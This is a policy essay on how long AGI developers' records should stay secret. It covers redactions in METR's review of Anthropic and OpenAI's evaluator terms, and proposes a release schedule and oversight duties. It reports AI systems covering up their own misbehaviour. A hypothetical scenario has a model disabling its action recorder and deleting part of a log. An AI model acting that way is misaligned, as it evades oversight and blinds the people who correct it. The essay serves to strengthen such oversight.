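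An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols for as long as the model was in use plus five years, according to The National Law Review. The amendments shortened that period, but they may have left a way to introduce release dates for records. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the state's regulator can consider further publication requirements.

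Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to keep documentation on a model for ten years after it goes on the market and to give it to regulators on request. The public gets summaries at most, and the code sets no date for publishing the rest.

### Redactions with no release date

The most important redactions so far are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic gave METR figures on training, computing power and the scores of internal models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI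 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to stop competitors from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The published terms set no date for releasing the redacted evidence.

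Anthropic's reason for secrecy should weaken with time, because competitors will discover some of the same things themselves and other details will become obsolete. Publishing in two or three years would therefore harm the company much less than publishing now. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a second reason for withholding information, that malicious people could use it, and this reason may not weaken at all.

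A later release could show that a developer was less sure of a claim than its public report suggested. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

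The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false. But it left out how uncertain the estimate was and how close it came to the early warning threshold Anthropic had set itself for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers learned about the difference within three months because METR had seen both versions and could describe it. If companies knew that their private versions would come out on a set date, they would have a reason to make the public ones match.

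Earlier reviews involved much less redaction. METR (2025) checked what Anthropic had removed from a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the cuts justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, identified every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but removed nothing. That review relied only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the acceleration study drew on far more private data. Evaluators with deeper access will see more that a company wants to hide, so the public can be left with conclusions it can't check.

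OpenAI's terms are stricter in some ways. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards. One of them, the nonprofit Transluce, described the conditions of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

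Apollo Research, another of the four, can't publish what OpenAI's employees say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

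OpenAI does accept one kind of delay that should end in publication. Its principles for assessors include time to fix findings before they are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). There is a good precedent in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so the maker can't extend the secrecy indefinitely by leaving the flaw unrepaired. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models has no such limit, so if it never releases a model, the public may never see the results.

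### The case for publishing at once

The AI Futures Project, which published Kokotajlo's warning about secret AGI, opposes most of this secrecy. In 2026 it proposed Plan A, an agreement between the US and China to regulate AI development jointly. The plan's supporting material compares four ways of handling research secrets, with a rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

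| Regime | How it works | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research is public at once, but weights, some training data and a few other details stay secret | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers work inside a secure site that auditors can inspect, and the public gets redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay on site and can't send information out | About 14% |
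| Shutdown | No large-scale AI research | Not applicable |

The first figure is below 100% partly because some progress comes from better datasets, which could stay secret. The second is high because researchers remember the algorithms when they leave work. If the guesses are right, filtering would hide most of the research from the public but reduce leaks by only 20 percentage points. The AI Futures Project says it has no expertise in security and would like specialists to make their own estimates.

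It recommends total transparency. Companies would store code, instructions to AI systems and the systems' reasoning in a database inside each research datacentre. Anyone could ask for material from it, and whatever left the building would also go into a free public archive. A limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make it hard to smuggle out a model's weights.

The argument for publication goes beyond the public's right to know. Governments would no longer depend for technical advice on company employees, who have a conflict of interest. Many more researchers could work on making the newest models safe. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors could see each one immediately, and outsiders could check whether anyone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to its makers. A published record would also make it easier to tell whether a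 regulator is biased or a company is complaining about fair treatment.

The plan has drawbacks, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Covert projects would get more of the algorithms. Companies might avoid research that could make their models look bad, because they couldn't hide the results. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably resist the plan. How much covert projects would gain depends heavily on the treaty. Under Plan A, the two governments would limit the discovery of new algorithms, so there would be fewer to leak. A company that published everything without such a deal would help competitors whose research had no such limits.

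In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR makes a narrower case for openness, that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job. A lag would reduce some of these benefits more than others. A safety method published two years late may no longer fit the models in use, and scientists can't influence a standard that companies have already adopted. But an evaluator who expects outsiders to check the work in two years still has a reason to do it properly now.

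No published proposal seems to call for releasing an AGI project's records after a fixed delay. The AI Futures Project lists the speed of disclosure as one of the choices a project faces, but none of its four regimes opens secret material on a set date. Charnock and colleagues come closest, suggesting that developers tell regulators about some facts first and the public a little later. Even under Plan A, a delayed-release rule could add something, because the plan's databases record what happens in datacentres and might never include an argument between company leaders in a meeting room.

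### Why five years is too long

The Fed's five-year lag suits a committee whose job changes slowly. If AI capabilities are improving at twice their former rate, as METR estimates, five years would bring as much progress as ten years at the old rate. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's figures, that AI could do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. With a five-year lag, a record made in December 2026 would open in December 2031, four years after that date.

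The greater problem is that the people who could punish misconduct may lose the power to do so. In the earlier example of the hidden test result, publication could deter with a lag of up to 19 years if someone was certain to be able to impose the penalty. If there is instead a 20% chance each year that the project's leaders put themselves beyond punishment, the longest lag that deters falls to about three and a half years. At 50% a year, it falls to about 16 months. Nobody knows the real figure, but that uncertainty is a reason for a short lag for records of conduct.

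Technical methods need the opposite treatment, because some become more dangerous with age. Suppose a secret training recipe costs $1 billion to run today and the cost halves every year. It would cost about $31 million after five years and about $1 million after ten. By then, a criminal group might be able to afford a recipe that only a few companies could use when the project sealed it. The weights of an old model can also become more dangerous, because people keep finding new ways to improve models after training. Better defences, such as vaccines or repaired software, could eventually make these secrets safe to publish, but no one can predict when.

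An event can be a better trigger for publication than a date. A description of a flaw is much safer to publish once the developer has repaired it, and there is little reason to keep an algorithm secret after a competitor has published it. The US government likewise waited until after the bombing of Hiroshima to release the Smyth Report, its account of the atomic bomb project. But an AGI project controls many of the relevant events. It can leave a flaw unrepaired, keep a model internal for years or secretly continue to use one it claims to have retired. A rule for publishing safety evidence therefore also needs a deadline, with the evidence released at the event or the deadline, whichever comes first.

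### A schedule for the four kinds of record

The table shows one possible schedule. The exact lags are judgements about how long each kind of secrecy is useful, and the precedents don't determine them.

| Kind of record | Event that starts release | Latest date | What can stay secret | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical methods | Someone else publishes the method, or a review finds it harmless | None, but a new review every two years | Weights, weapons information and anything else still dangerous | A panel of outside technical and security experts |
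| Safety evidence | Release or retirement of the model | Six months after the test | Details that would help someone defeat a safeguard, until its repair | Outside overseers, with appeal to a judge |
| Deliberations and decisions | The project stops keeping records or shuts out the overseers | Two years after the meeting | Dangerous technical details and the names of junior staff | A judge |
| Logs of AI systems | Publication of a test result or decision that relies on them | Two years after the entry | Personal data, customers' data and dangerous content | Overseers, with AI doing the first sorting |

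The project's leaders can argue for an exemption in every row but can't grant one. If a panel fails to meet, technical methods stay secret, because a mistaken release could be catastrophic and irreversible. The other records are then published, except for details that the overseers have already set aside as dangerous, so a government that wanted to hide a vote would have to ask a judge openly.

Safety evidence has the shortest lag because people need it while they can still object. Six months gives the project more time to repair a flaw than Project Zero's 90 days, and the overseers can withhold the dangerous details for longer if the repair takes more time. They shouldn't withhold the result itself, because knowing that a model failed a test for sabotage helps an attacker very little.

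Publishing deliberations after two years would preserve about 90% of the career incentive, at an annual discount factor of 0.95, and give prosecutors about three years before the usual federal time limit runs out. The drawback is that it would strengthen the conformity effect more than a longer delay would. The project could reduce that effect by publishing only votes, written assessments and dissents after two years. The overseers would keep the recording of the discussion and release it only if it contradicted the written account. Members could then think aloud without expecting strangers to read every remark, but couldn't use the unpublished part of a meeting to plan a cover-up.

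The trigger for opening the minutes of deliberations early is meant for an emergency. Leaders planning to seize power would probably switch off the project's recorders or exclude outsiders first, and waiting two years at that point would be useless. Trustees outside the project's control could open the minutes immediately. A broken recorder shouldn't be enough to justify opening them, so the overseers would have to confirm within a few days that the failure was deliberate. If they couldn't get in to check, the trustees should assume it was.

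A government project would need a statute to follow this schedule, because the existing rules for classified records would otherwise apply. For private companies, legislators could add the schedule to the reporting requirements that California and New York already have. A company could also adopt the schedule in a contract with its evaluators, though the company would probably keep the power to change the contract.

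### Logs that AI systems produce

An AI system that does research leaves far more writing behind than a person does. It receives instructions as text, usually works through problems in text, and sends commands to other programs, and software can save all of this automatically. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission could discuss a plan without writing anything down, but a leader who asks an AI to draft one has already put the request in writing. As AI systems take over more of a project's work, these logs will record more of its conduct.

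That makes the logs a target for tampering. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and wanted developers to protect the tools that monitor AI as critical security systems. The software that saves the logs should run on separate computers that the AI can't change, and it should send the overseers a count of entries every day. The logs need the same protection from people. Helms had the MKULTRA files destroyed, and an administrator with permission to delete log entries could otherwise erase an embarrassing instruction in a few seconds.

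Complete logs can still be misleading, because a model's written reasoning may not match what determined its answer. Developers could also build models that reason in long strings of numbers instead of words, which would leave a full record that nobody could read. The AI Futures Project expects competition to push companies towards such models unless they can see that rivals aren't building them. A delayed publication rule should therefore require the project to record any decision to use a model whose reasoning people can't read, and the reasons for that decision.

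The logs would be too large for people to review every entry. Suppose a project's logs hold 10 million entries, of which 100 show someone trying to hide a safety problem. An AI reviewer that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags one harmless entry in a thousand would flag 95 real cases and about 10,000 false alarms, few enough for people to read. The same accuracy would be much less adequate if the 100 entries contained weapons information, since releasing everything the reviewer did not flag would publish five of them. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce this to about 0.25 on average, but only if the two made unrelated mistakes, and models trained on similar data may well miss the same things.

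This is why the schedule releases logs in stages, beginning with extracts that support a published test or decision. The reviewing model should also come from a different developer. If the project's own model sorted its own logs, it could hide its misbehaviour, and its makers could train it to favour them. Agencies have tested AI on old diplomatic cables, but those tests did not involve a model reviewing its own records.

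### One decision, month by month

Suppose a company finishes training a powerful model in January 2027 and secretly decides to use it for research even though it failed a safety test. Under the proposed schedule, events might go like this.

- January 2027: Testers check whether the model will disable the software that records its actions. It does so in 6 of 200 trials, and the company's own limit is one. The test system sends the result straight to the overseers, and the company publishes a code that fixes the record's contents.
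- February: The board votes 4–2 to use the model anyway, with extra monitoring. The chief executive argues that a competitor is only weeks behind. The company's computers won't run the model until someone enters the number of a recorded vote, so the directors can't settle the matter in a corridor. The two who disagree write down why.
- March: The overseers read the minutes and inspect the monitoring. They have the power to stop the model, but allow it to continue on condition that it has no access to the systems that store the logs.
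- April: The company drafts its regular summary of internal risks for California. The draft describes the January test as "passed with conditions". The overseers compare it with the original result and insist on a correction.
- May: The model finds another route to the logs and deletes part of one. The monitoring catches this, and the overseers order the company to switch the model off until it has repaired the fault.
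- July: Six months after the test, the company has to publish the score, its own limit and the fact that it used the model after the failure. The overseers let it withhold the exact instructions that led the model to disable the recorder, because the repair isn't finished.
- September: The company completes the repair, so the exemption ends and the instructions come out.
- February 2029: The vote, the written reasons and the two dissents become public, with the names of the directors.

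If only the laws of California and New York applied, the public might learn none of this. Internal use doesn't count as deployment, so the company wouldn't have to publish a report on the model. The failed test wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, because the legal definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. What happened in May might count, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, the public would see it only as part of an anonymous total.

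The chief executive knows in February that the test result will come out in July, when customers, investors and legislators can still react. This gives the board a strong reason to delay using the model, or at least to have a better argument for using it than a competitor's progress. The directors' votes stay secret for longer, so an unsure director can change sides at the next meeting without having to explain it to the press.

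The prospect of publication could also distort the January test, because the company has a reason to choose easy tests if every failure becomes public within six months. The AI Futures Project worries about this effect on safety research under total transparency, and a short lag does little to remove it. The overseers should therefore choose some of the tests themselves and publish how many they planned, so that readers can see whether any results are missing.

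If the model had escaped in March, an honest report in July would have come too late to help. Until July, the main protection was the overseers' power to switch the model off.

### What overseers must do before publication

Overseers need access that doesn't depend on the project's goodwill. At OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. For a project with no public products, that disclosure might come too late, so overseers should receive test results and minutes automatically. They also need to be able to look around without justifying every question in advance, or they are likely to miss problems that nobody has thought of yet.

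Overseers can't read every record, so they have to sample. If 1% of a project's records are false or incomplete, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if a single crucial record out of 10,000 is false, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including it. Overseers should therefore check the records of every decision to train, use or release a major model, and sample the rest.

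Overseers should also compare the project's public statements with what it says internally, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's August report. They should correct a misleading public statement immediately if they can do so without revealing a dangerous detail. They should mark each redaction with its reason and the event or date that will end it. The current agreements would not prevent evaluators from asking companies for this information now. A company that refused to set a date could still state what would have to change before it published the redacted passage.

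If overseers find that a project has ignored an order to stop a model, or that its leaders are giving themselves secret control of it, they need a legal right to tell legislators and courts without waiting for scheduled publication. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the redacted parts of METR's assessment without publishing them. A standing right of access would be quicker than a subpoena, and it wouldn't depend on legislators already suspecting that something was wrong.

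The overseers may become too friendly with the project, especially since few people can do the work. Apollo's team at OpenAI has six members. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends, which is reasonable for security but could let a company turn away its toughest critics. A public body should appoint an AGI project's overseers, with a separate security check. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but a permanent inspectorate will need a steady income. New York's law offers a model. It makes large developers share the cost of the state office that supervises them, so the office doesn't depend on any one company for its funding.

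Overseers' notes should follow the same two-year schedule as the board's minutes. In the example, readers in 2029 would learn that the overseers had let the model keep running in March, two months before it deleted part of a log. They could then ask whether the overseers had good reasons or simply trusted the company's monitoring.
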